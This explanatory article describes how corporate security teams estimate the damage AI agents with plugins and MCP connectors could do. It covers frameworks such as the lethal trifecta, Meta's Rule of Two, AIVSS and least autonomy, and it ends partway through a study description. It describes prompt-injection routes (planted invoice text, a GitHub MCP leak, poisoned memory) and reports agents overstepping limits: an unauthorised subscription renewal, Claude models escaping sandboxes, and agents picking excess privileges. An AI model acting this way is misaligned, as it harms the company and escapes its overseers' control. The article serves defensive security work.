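# Blast Radius of AI Agents with Plugins: How Corporate Security Teams Assess It

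## AI agents, plugins and the idea of a blast radius

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software, whereas a simple chatbot only writes replies. Companies now connect agents to mail, shared files, accounting systems and customer databases, and give them office work that employees used to do. An agent with this access can also send a confidential file to the wrong address, pay the wrong supplier or delete records. Security teams call the extent of this possible damage the agent's blast radius, and they try to judge it before the agent starts work because some of the damage is permanent. Plugins, which are installable packages that add abilities to an agent, make the blast radius harder to judge because one installation can change what the agent can reach.

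### The parts of an agent

Most companies pay supplier invoices every week. When an invoice arrives by email as a PDF, somebody has to read it, match it to a purchase order, check the amount and the supplier's details, enter it in the accounting system and send it for payment. When an agent does this work, a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) reads the invoice and picks the next step. The model itself only produces text, so other software, called the harness, connects it to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which it works. The harness gives the model the invoice, carries out the step the model picks and returns the result, and the model then picks the next one.

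Each action an agent can take, such as searching a mailbox, looking up a purchase order or submitting a payment, is a tool. Tools for an outside service usually come through a connector, which links the agent to an account at that service. The connector needs a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that proves to the service that a request comes from an account with access. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its Claude apps that connectors reach outside services with the account the user connects. If an accounts clerk links her mailbox, the mail system records each request under her account, whether she or the agent made it.

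Many connectors rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to agents. The program that offers them is called an MCP server. It may run locally, on the clerk's computer, or remotely, on machines the service provider operates. A skill is simpler. It is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a kind of task. The accounts department might write one that explains how to match an invoice with an order and what to do when the amounts differ.

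A plugin can bundle all of these with sub-agents that take over part of the work. A single "invoice" plugin could add invoice-handling instructions, mail and accounting connectors, and a sub-agent for chasing missing orders. On Anthropic's business plans, the connectors stay idle until an administrator adds them and the employee signs in, but the skills load immediately, and some plugin parts can run code on the employee's computer. According to Anthropic's guide to Cowork, its agent for general office work, administrators can also require a plugin for the whole organisation, which prevents employees from removing it.

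Early plugins did much less than current ones. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a plugin mechanism in March 2023, and Willison's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) noted its use for looking up restaurants and fetching data from other services. Even then, Iqbal warned in *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAIs ChatGPT Plugins* against trusting plugins implicitly, because outside developers write them. Anthropic announced plugins for Cowork on 30 January 2026 in *Customize Cowork with plugins*. Less than a month later, its *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026) introduced private plugin marketplaces for companies, connectors to Gmail, Google Drive and the signing service Docusign, and plugins for whole departments. The human resources plugin drafts offer letters and runs compensation analyses.

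### A valid credential and an unexpected renewal

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for chief information security officers and their staff, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each handle invoices. All three do about equally well on a routine invoice. The employee reviews and submits it, the program matches it against fixed rules, and the agent interprets it and uses its approved tools. In a more complicated case, the company's subscription to a document-signing service that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse.

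The employee recognises a renewal as a new commitment and takes it to someone with the authority to decide. The program stops because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that a renewal would let it keep processing the invoices, and try to pay for it. The payment system might well allow the payment, since the vendor may be approved and the amount may be under the limit. But renewing means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

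OpenAI uses the example to distinguish access from authority. A valid credential lets the payment system accept a request, even if nobody at the company wanted that payment. The example is invented and its employee is conscientious, whereas real employees sometimes renew subscriptions without asking, so the contrast with a conventional program is more telling. A conventional program cannot improvise, and this acts as a safeguard that nobody had to design. An agent is useful largely because it can improvise, so the company has to build in a stopping point deliberately. OpenAI suggests limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, so that routine invoices are paid while the renewal waits for a decision.

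*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out a rule for this sort of problem, called least privilege. Under this rule, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires, mainly so that an accident or error does less damage. The invoice agent may therefore read purchase orders but not personnel files, and may submit payments but not edit a supplier's bank details. The rule helps less with the renewal, because a renewal is a payment and the agent needs the power to pay.

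Another old idea, the confused deputy, explains how a program can misuse a privilege it holds for good reason. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. A user who had no authority to change the billing file named it as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy traced the fault to a program that "serves two masters", with authority from each and no way to keep the two apart.

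An invoice agent is in much the same position, as it holds the clerk's access and reads whatever suppliers send. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply such deputies at superhuman rates. Agents are also easier to confuse, because anyone who can get a document in front of one can supply whole sentences, while Hardy's user could supply only a file name. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, text in an attachment might steer the invoice agent towards a different bank account. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep commands separate from data. The clerk's request and the supplier's text both reach the model as language,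 and the model can mistake one for the other. How often this happens depends on the model and on how many attempts an attacker gets.

### From server failures to agents

Engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives to describe how far a failure spreads. In cloud computing, *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025) defines it as the maximum impact of a system failure or a faulty change. Engineers usually limit it by splitting a service into isolated units, called cells, so that a fault in one leaves the rest running. Smaller cells reduce the blast radius but make the system more complex to operate.

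An outage at Amazon's cloud business shows what engineers meant by blast radius. On the morning of 28 February 2017, an authorised employee was following an established procedure while working on a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the employee entered part of a command incorrectly and removed far more servers than intended. Two other subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed. AWS then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot take a subsystem below its minimum capacity, and brought forward work on dividing the service into smaller cells "to reduce blast radius".

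No attacker was involved, and the credential was valid. The fault lay in a tool that let one mistaken instruction go too far, and the invoice agent raises the same concern. So does chaos engineering, where teams cause small failures in live systems to find weaknesses. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* describes experiments that affected more users than planned and needed an emergency stop.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by engineers at Google, applies the term to attacks as well as accidents. It compares limiting a blast radius to dividing a ship into compartments so that it stays afloat when damaged. During an incident, responders can seal off one compartment and keep it for analysis while they restore the others. Google applies the same reasoning to credentials. If a program that handles photos and another that handles chats run under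 the same account, an intruder who takes over either one can read both the photos and the chats, whereas separate accounts would limit the intruder to one or the other. Security teams can extend this reasoning to an AI agent by asking which accounts it holds.

The analogy with servers has a weak point. A server failure spreads mostly because other systems depend on the server, and service returns once engineers restore it, as S3's did by the early afternoon. An agent does damage through actions it has permission to take, and some of these can't be undone, such as sending a customer list to a stranger. OpenAI therefore asks reviewers which outcomes would be irreversible or hard to detect, and defines blast radius as only the harm still possible after enforced controls.

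### How likely, how bad, and where failures start

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article Anthropic published in May 2026, divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to the article, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as models become more capable and receive more access. For example, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have immediately rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was routine by the time the article appeared.

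The two quantities can move in opposite directions and leave a company worse off. Suppose the invoice agent becomes half as likely to make a serious payment error, and the company responds by raising the sum the agent can pay without a second signature from $1,000 to $50,000. If an error costs the full sum, the expected loss is 25 times what it was.

Anthropic sells agents, and its claim that the likelihood is falling concerns its own models and safeguards, so a customer has reason to check it against the task at hand. According to the article, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Potential damage is easier for a company to control because it depends heavily on the access the company grants. For example, an accounts department can set the payment limit even though it cannot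 retrain the model.

Anthropic also sorts failures by where they start. User misuse ranges from an employee who intends harm to one who carelessly tells the agent to skip a check he finds annoying. Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that no one asked for. The unwanted renewal would count, and so do cases in which Claude models escaped a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, to complete a task. External attack covers prompt injection and conventional hacking of the software around the model.

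Reviewers have to judge the likelihood of each kind of failure separately, since having trustworthy employees does not stop an attacker from hiding instructions in an invoice. But a single limit on damage can work against all of them. If a password never enters the environment where the agent runs, the agent cannot leak it from there, whether the cause is a careless employee, an unexpected action by the model or an outsider. The main practical reason to assess the blast radius on its own is that reviewers can limit the harm without first predicting which kind of failure will occur.

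### Who reviews an agent and what they decide

In a large company, the security team under the chief information security officer usually leads the review, but it cannot do the work alone. OpenAI wants every agent to have an accountable owner and a stated business purpose. The natural owner for the invoice agent is somebody in finance who knows which payments are routine. Administrators then put the decision into effect through settings. On Anthropic's business plans, for instance, they control which plugin sources employees see and whether employees may add their own. A provider that runs the agent platform takes on much of the security of the service itself, but the customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach and when a person must approve an action.

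The reviewers may approve the agent as proposed, restrict it, for example by letting it prepare payments that a clerk then releases, or refuse it. Anthropic similarly decided in April 2026 not to ship its model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too high. The company expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as safeguards matured and defenders strengthened critical systems, so a refusal may be temporary.

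OpenAI advises a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment, if the change could affect its impact. If the finance department later connects its invoice agent to the document-signing service, the agent may be able to sign the renewal as well as pay for it, and the earlier approval no longer covers everything it can do.

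## How the possible damage is defined and estimated

To decide whether a new connector invalidates an earlier approval, reviewers need to estimate what the agent could do before and after the change. OpenAI breaks this estimate into three quantities. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

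A control that looks strict can still allow a large maximum completed effect. For example, if the invoice agent needs a second signature for any payment above $1,000 but nothing limits the number of payments, it can make fifty payments of $1,000 each and spend $50,000 before anyone has to approve one.

The decision also has to be independent of the agent. An instruction to "ask first" does not count, because an agent that is mistaken or manipulated may ignore it. OpenAI says that instructions can guide an agent's behaviour, but that containing it requires controls outside the model.

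OpenAI gives reviewers five questions to work through. In paraphrase, they are:

- What can the agent read or alter, and what can it set in motion?
- Which systems, credentials and outside destinations come within its reach?
- Which outcomes would be irreversible, expensive or subject to regulation, and which would be hard to notice afterwards?
- Which untrusted inputs could affect its plan or its choice of tools?
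- What stands outside the agent and would limit the damage if it went wrong?

The answers are descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI provides no scale or weights, so two careful reviewers could describe an agent identically and still disagree about whether to approve it.

### Lasting damage and unnoticed damage

The size of an incident alone is a poor guide to its harm, because some damage is permanent. A company may need only an afternoon to recover 10,000 files deleted by an agent if it has a good backup from the night before, but no backup can repair the leak of a single salary spreadsheet. OpenAI adds that reading data may change nothing in a system and still lead to a disclosure that nobody can reliably undo.

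The longer damage goes unnoticed, the more it can grow, and it can become permanent. Suppose an agent overwrites 20 delivery addresses a day with wrong ones at a company that keeps backups for 30 days. If staff notice after two days, they have 40 addresses to restore. If they notice after 40 days, they have 800, and the backups no longer include the original versions of the addresses that were changed first.

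Agents make detection harder because they work with valid credentials, so a harmful action can look like an ordinary one. Companies already run software that monitors their computers for malicious behaviour, but this software recognises what a program does, not what anyone intended, as McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos. If an employee legitimately asks an agent to delete a directory and the agent deletes the wrong one, the command does not look malicious.

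### A support agent, worked through

The following example is invented, though OpenAI makes the same point with a similar agent, without figures. A company wants an agent to answer customers' questions. The agent can read all 40,000 customer records, with no approval needed and no limit on how many it reads. It can also draft emails, but a person must approve each one before the mail system sends it. Email appears to be the only way for data to leave.

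The reachable surface is then 40,000 records, the ability to read and draft, and any email address a reviewer accepts. The maximum completed effect is that the agent reads all 40,000 records, which it can do without anyone's approval. The effective blast radius includes the exposure of those records inside the company's systems and those of the model provider, which processes whatever the agent reads. It also includes any customer data that a reviewer lets through by mistake, which is more likely when reviewers see too many requests.

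Human review of an agent's outgoing email does not reduce the number of records the agent has already read. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent, through its own error or because of instructions planted in the message, reads 300 records before it drafts a harmless reply. The reviewer sees only the reply. Whether the reviewer approves or rejects it, the agent already has 300 people's details in its working context, and the company's logs may hold a copy.

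The company now restricts the agent to the 25 cases assigned to it, with one customer record per case, and the database enforces the restriction. This reduces the number of records at risk by a factor of 1,600, which even a careful reviewer at the approval step could not have achieved. However, 25 is only the number at risk at any one moment. If the agent receives 25 new cases every working day, it will read 6,250 records in a year of 250 working days, and a log or memory that keeps them all would slowly recreate much of the original exposure.

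Then a tester discovers that the agent's tool for looking up web pages will request any address. A web request carries text to whoever runs the site, so the agent could pass customer data to an outsider without going through the approval step for email, which still works as designed. The maximum completed effect rises from reading 25 records to disclosing them to an outsider.

| State of the agent | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
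|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 40,000 records; email, with approval | Internal exposure of 40,000 records; outside disclosure through messages a person approves | Reading 40,000 records |
| Access cut to 25 cases | 25 records; email, with approval | Internal exposure of 25 records; outside disclosure through messages a person approves | Reading 25 records |
| Web route found | 25 records; email, with approval; any website, without approval | Disclosure of 25 records to outsiders | Sending 25 records to an outsider |

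If the tester had found the web route before the company restricted access, the last figure would have been 40,000. The agent had the web tool from the start, so the estimates in the first two rows were already too low when the reviewers made them. OpenAI advises companies to test capabilities in combination as well as one at a time, because an agent needs both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out in order to leak it.

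### Rules about combinations of access

Several published rules help reviewers spot dangerous combinations without tracing every path. They all concern prompt injection but cover different harms.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide for users of its office agent, names two conditions for a successful attack. Claude must be able to read information from outside the user's trust boundary (the sources the user controls and considers safe), and it must be able to take actions that could compromise the user. If either condition is missing, attacks "become more difficult" but are not ruled out.

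The second condition covers payments, deletions and leaks, so it will rarely miss a dangerous agent. But any agent that handles outside mail and can do something consequential meets both conditions, and much of the office work companies want agents to do involves both. A reviewer can use the conditions to establish that a risk exists, but they are little help in deciding which agent to worry about first.

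Anthropic also separates read tools, which let Claude access content, from write tools, which let it act, and considers write tools riskier. This division can mislead, because a tool that appears only to read, such as the support agent's web tool, may also send data. Anthropic restricts Cowork's own web fetching to search results and addresses the user has shared, which considerably limits this way of sending data.

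*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect private data and send it to them. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing.

The three capabilities often arrive through separate tools, and Willison worries that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which an attacker can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. Vendors usually fix such problems in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this for a combination that a customer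 has assembled, so a company can still end up with the trifecta by connecting two products that their vendors have each secured.

Willison also distrusts filters said to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better.

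The trifecta doesn't cover destruction. Suppose the support agent loses email and web access but gains the power to delete customer records. The trifecta is then incomplete because the agent can no longer send data to an outsider, but an instruction in a customer's message could still make it delete all 25 records.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes much of this gap. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

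- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as deleting a record. The support agent with deletion rights therefore has all three properties and fails. An agent that needs all three may run only if it is supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

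Meta illustrates the choice with an agent that manages a user's inbox. The designer can let it process only mail from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no sensitive data, or restrict it to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each option blocks the attack at a different point and limits the user in a different way. An agent's properties may also change partway through a session. For instance, it may browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The company would also have to remove the agent's ability to alter those systems, or text planted on a web page could still cause damage inside them.

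By Meta's reasoning, the support agent complies while a person approves every email and stops complying once it can make unrestricted web requests, whether it can read 40,000 records or 25. The rule covers kinds of access, not amounts, so a company that relied on it alone would have no reason to cut the number of readable records, the change that reduced exposure most. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

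### Objections and replies

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule and acknowledged that his own covered only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state. He argued that this pair could do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data.

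Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the category of sensitive systems includes any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it is private. An agent without such access can change only unimportant things, such as files in a closed test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

The reply repairs the logic but makes the rule depend heavily on the meaning of "sensitive." Consider an agent that reads customers' comments and can edit the prices on a public website. A reviewer who takes "sensitive" to mean "secret" would approve the agent because the prices are public, even though a planted comment could make it set every price to a dollar. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the reviewer would reject it. The company therefore needs a list of systems that matter, and the rule's reliability depends on the quality of that list.

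Meta counts properties within a session, but some agents keep notes between sessions. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads every time the agent starts. An agent might browse the web on Monday with no access to private data and save a note planted by an attacker. On Tuesday it might open customer records and send email without reading anything new from outside. Each session appears to have only two properties, but the two sessions together make the attack possible. Reviewers can catch this if they treat the agent's memory as an untrustworthy input, and McKerchar advises companies to log every write to memory as a security event.

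None of the three rules covers an agent that gets something wrong. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that can reach and change production systems, the live systems a business runs on. The agent complies with Meta's rule because filters keep untrustworthy text away from it, but it could still wreck those systems by mistake. Meta says its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, describes a scenario in which an agent takes a request to clear a cache as an order to delete a computer's root directory. Either an attacker or an ordinary misunderstanding could cause this.

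McKerchar also objects on practical grounds that people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on it. He has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful. Strict limits on where data can go would take an agent out of the trifecta, but a research agent needs to visit sites nobody listed in advance. Meta concedes that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background work where human approval is disruptive. Companies will probably use these rules more to find where an agent needs an approval step or a technical limit than to reject agents.

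### Scoring an agent's risk

A security team that has 60 agents but time to fix only five needs a ranking, which none of these rules provides. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System for agents (AIVSS) is meant to provide one. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). In mid-2026, the security company Spektion described AIVSS as early-stage and still at that version.

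AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Assessors add to a flaw's CVSS score to account for the agent that contains it. The reasoning is that the same flaw does more harm in an agent that can read a database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

To find the added amount, assessors rate the agent on ten factors: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

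AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS base score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T reflects how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, from 0.50 for a theoretical flaw to 1.00 for one under active attack, with a default of 0.97. M is 1.00 if the company's safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's ten worked scenarios, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The ten ratings add up to 6.5, so the agent adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the total to 7.1 and raises the severity from "low" to "high". OWASP concludes from cases like this that when most of the score comes from the agent, a company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the underlying flaw will barely lower the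 risk.

The final scores separate serious cases poorly. Base scores in the ten scenarios run from 2.1 to 9.4, but the final scores all lie between 7.1 and 10.0, with seven rated "critical" and three "high". OWASP assumed no effective safeguards in any of the scenarios. The choice of M has a large effect, because with strong safeguards no score can exceed 6.7 ("medium"), however severe the flaw. The scenario in which an attacker misuses an agent's tools to infect internal systems falls from 9.9 to 6.6. A company that is optimistic about its safeguards can therefore downgrade a critical problem to medium with one judgement, although OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can show validated ones.

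AIVSS would also barely reflect the most effective change to the support agent, the cut from 40,000 records to 25. None of the ten factors counts records, so the cut could affect only the base score, through coarse ratings for the loss of confidentiality. Read-only tools score 0, and so does an agent whose actions always wait for a person, even if it can read the entire customer database. The ten factors also carry equal weight, so the ability to rewrite its own code adds no more to an agent's score than a long memory does.

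OWASP warns assessors not to average scores or treat differences within a severity band, such as between 9.4 and 9.7, as meaningful, because the scale ranks agents without measuring how far apart they are. The designers agreed on the 0.67 floor among themselves, and OWASP plans to adjust it when companies report how well their safeguards work. The ten scenarios show how to calculate the score, but they don't test whether agents with higher scores cause greater losses. For now, the ten ratings are probably more useful than the total, because they show a company which features of an agent to restrict.

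### Permissions spread over several agents

A company may approve two agents separately and overlook what they can do together. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and noted that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single action is harmful. Suppose the support agent in the invented example writes case notes, and another agent reads them and approves refunds. A customer who plants an instruction in a message to the support agent may be able to influence refunds, although the support agent has no permission to issue any.

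*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a formal method for finding such combinations. Least privilege concerns what one identity can access, while Parisel's "least autonomy" also covers what an agent could cause through other agents it can influence.

The method begins with a tree of the company's resources, in which the company divides into divisions, departments and finally individual systems. Parisel then measures the distance between two actions by how far up the tree one must go to find a unit that contains both:

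d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of that shared unit, counting the whole company as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions in the same small department are close together, and the basic distance quadruples with each level the shared unit moves up the hierarchy. In Parisel's illustration, finance and engineering both belong to an operations division at depth 1, so two highly sensitive resources in them are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. If they shared only the whole company, the distance would be 0.875.

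Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius". It measures how widely an agent's powers reach across the company's internal boundaries, whereas OpenAI's version measures how much harm remains after controls. A high value means the agent can connect parts of the business that the company had reason to keep apart.

Parisel next maps how agents can influence each other. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, as long as the distance their powers cover reaches a threshold the company has chosen. Following the arrows gives each agent's "effective autonomy", which is its own actions plus those of every agent it could influence. A set of agents passes if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a fixed budget, the company has authorised every arrow, and the map contains none of the combinations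 that Parisel classes as collusion. This applies whether or not the agents intend anything.

In one illustration, an agent requests access to a restricted release and also writes the evidence for the request. A second agent reads this evidence and decides whether to grant access. Each agent has a value of about 0.22, well below the budget of 0.5, so each looks acceptable alone. Parisel's method flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the decision, a risk that an ordinary permission review would miss.

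To use the method, a company must supply the resource tree, sensitivity labels, every agent's permissions, a list of which approvals unlock which resources, the boundaries it wants to preserve and the two numerical limits. The method produces the influence map and a list of violations, each with the agents involved. A computer can easily handle the calculation, since 100 agents with 50 actions each produce about 25 million pairs to compare. Keeping the inputs accurate while departments add connectors and plugins is likely to be much harder.

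The method also has limitations. It assigns a distance of zero between reading a database and deleting it because both actions concern the same resource. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability or financial loss, and the model ignores the order and timing of actions. An arrow shows that influence is possible, whether or not any data has flowed, so the map will probably flag some harmless pairs. Parisel tested the method only on an invented company and left the precision of its warnings to future work, so a security team that adopted it today would not know how many false alarms to expect.

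## What plugins and connectors let an agent reach

Installing one plugin can make an inventory of an agent's permissions out of date. Suppose an accounts clerk adds the "invoice" plugin from the earlier example, and it includes a small program that reads scanned invoices on her computer, along with its skills, connectors and sub-agent. She clicks "Add" once, but some parts work immediately, others wait for a sign-in, and they don't all run in the same place.

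### One installation, part by part

The skills are ready first. They hold no credentials, but they can direct the agent to use access it already has. According to Anthropic, a bundled connector needs no further step if the employee has already connected it. If the clerk linked her mailbox months ago to summarise newsletters, a new skill can have the agent search it for supplier emails without another sign-in.

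An administrator must still approve a connector that is new to the company, and the employee must sign in to it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* calls this a "two-gate model". Cowork's connections run through Anthropic's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude*, so a custom connector needs a server that Anthropic can reach over the public internet. If a company's accounting system is behind a firewall, adding a connector to it would mean changing the network to let those connections in, as well as changing the agent.

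Sub-agents and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) work in Cowork and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they can run commands on the employee's computer. They have no effect in ordinary chat.

| Part of the plugin | Whose access it uses | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | None of its own; it directs access the agent already has | Chat, Cowork and Claude Code |
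| Connector to an outside service | The account the employee signs in with | The provider's servers |
| Sub-agent or hook | The employee's, when it runs commands on her computer | Cowork and Claude Code |
| Local MCP server | The same as any program the employee runs | Claude Code, and Cowork sessions on her computer |

The plugin is tied to the clerk's account, so if she adds it in chat and later signs in to Claude Code with that account, Claude Code downloads it and runs all of it, including the hooks and local servers. A reviewer who tries a plugin only in chat therefore sees its most limited version.

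Cowork sessions can run in Anthropic's cloud or on the employee's computer, where Claude runs code in an isolated virtual machine. Anthropic warns that isolation limits where this code runs, but not what Claude reads or does through the access it has. For example, an agent in an isolated cloud environment can still send mail from the employee's account.

### Local and remote MCP servers

The program that reads scanned invoices is a local MCP server. The harness starts it as a separate process on the clerk's computer, with the same permissions as any other program she runs. It needs only one folder of scans, but it could also open her contracts and tax records. Phone apps normally have to request such access. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that MCP servers typically run with few or no isolation boundaries. The network limits that a company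 sets for Cowork don't apply to MCP servers either, although administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can disable local servers.

A remote server runs on its operator's machines, so it can't browse the clerk's files by itself. It receives what the agent sends and can use whatever accounts she has linked to it. Because it accepts requests over a network, it also has to check who is sending them.

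Many remote MCP servers don't require a login. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 3,233, or about 41%, offered their tools to anyone who connected. Most of the open servers they inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 41% overstates how many would leak business records. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

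The researchers also tested 119 servers that require a login through OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act on her account at another without sharing her password. Every server had at least one flaw, and some flaws could let an attacker take over an account. The sample leaves out 316 servers that the researchers couldn't test because of strict corporate access controls, so well-guarded servers may be safer.

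A reviewer can compare local and remote servers by what a single compromise would expose. A compromised local server mainly exposes one employee's computer and whatever she can reach from it, while a compromised remote server may expose the linked accounts of every customer who uses it.

### Access the agent inherits

A connector usually acts with the rights of the person who signed in, so the mail or file system still applies its own permissions, and the agent can't open a file that person couldn't open. However, most employees have access to far more than they ever open.

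Suppose someone in human resources mistakenly shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company in 2019. A clerk has always had access to the folder but has never come across it. When she asks her agent to find everything the company paid to contractors last year, it searches every file she can open, and the salary reviews may come up. The old mistake was mostly harmless while finding the files took effort. If the company has 5,000 over-shared files, she would need about 83 hours to look through them at one a minute, but an agent can search them by subject in a single request.

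Credentials can also be much broader than the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, for any repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. A token restricted to reading that repository would have stopped the GitHub attack described earlier, in which a public issue led an agent to expose private code. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, so the broad token is tempting.

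Access also tends to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that servers request more permissions as they gain features but don't give any up when features are retired. An attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all the tools loaded at the time.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and permissions, so that the invoice agent can have less access than the clerk. Parkinson and colleagues caution that permissions broad enough for all of a general-purpose agent's varied work will often exceed what a particular task needs. A server may also mix up identities. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of publicly available MCP servers, found that many reuse an authorisation without tying it to the caller, so one person's request could use access that someone else approved.

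### New risk or inherited risk

Security writers disagree about whether agents create new risks. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, similarly treats agent security as reframing what security teams already know, with identities, controls and accountability for agents.

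Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First* (2026) recommends taking an inventory of credentials before deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. A team may spend two weeks deciding that its agent should read support tickets and never touch production systems. But if the agent runs inside an existing application, it can reach whatever that application's accounts and keys can reach, regardless of what the team intended. Convective is a consultancy that sells this kind of work, but the advice follows directly from how credentials work.

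There is good evidence that excessive privileges predate AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

Zhou and colleagues argue that remote MCP servers differ from conventional OAuth services in ways that give attackers new openings. Many of these servers let unfamiliar client programs register themselves automatically, because nobody could register every agent and desktop app by hand. Flaws in this registration affected 96.6% of the 119 servers they tested. With many servers, authority also passes from the user's app to the MCP server and then to a third service.

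Security teams can sort these cases by what would remove the risk. Correcting the permissions on the salary folder removes the exposure for employees and agents alike, so that risk is inherited. Correcting old permissions wouldn't protect the customer database that anyone could query through an MCP server, because the company created that route when it deployed the server. Most of a typical company's exposure is probably inherited, so an audit of existing access is the sensible place to start. But an audit completed before a plugin is installed can't cover the servers and code that come with it.

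The agent's own choices are harder to classify. An employee and an agent with identical permissions may use them differently. Researchers have measured how often agents choose more power than a task requires.

### How often agents choose more access than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios, in fields from healthcare to cloud infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent had a task and six tools, any of which could do the job. Three tools had low privileges and three had high ones, such as administrator rights or access to more data. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were adequate, so the agent never needed a high-privilege one.

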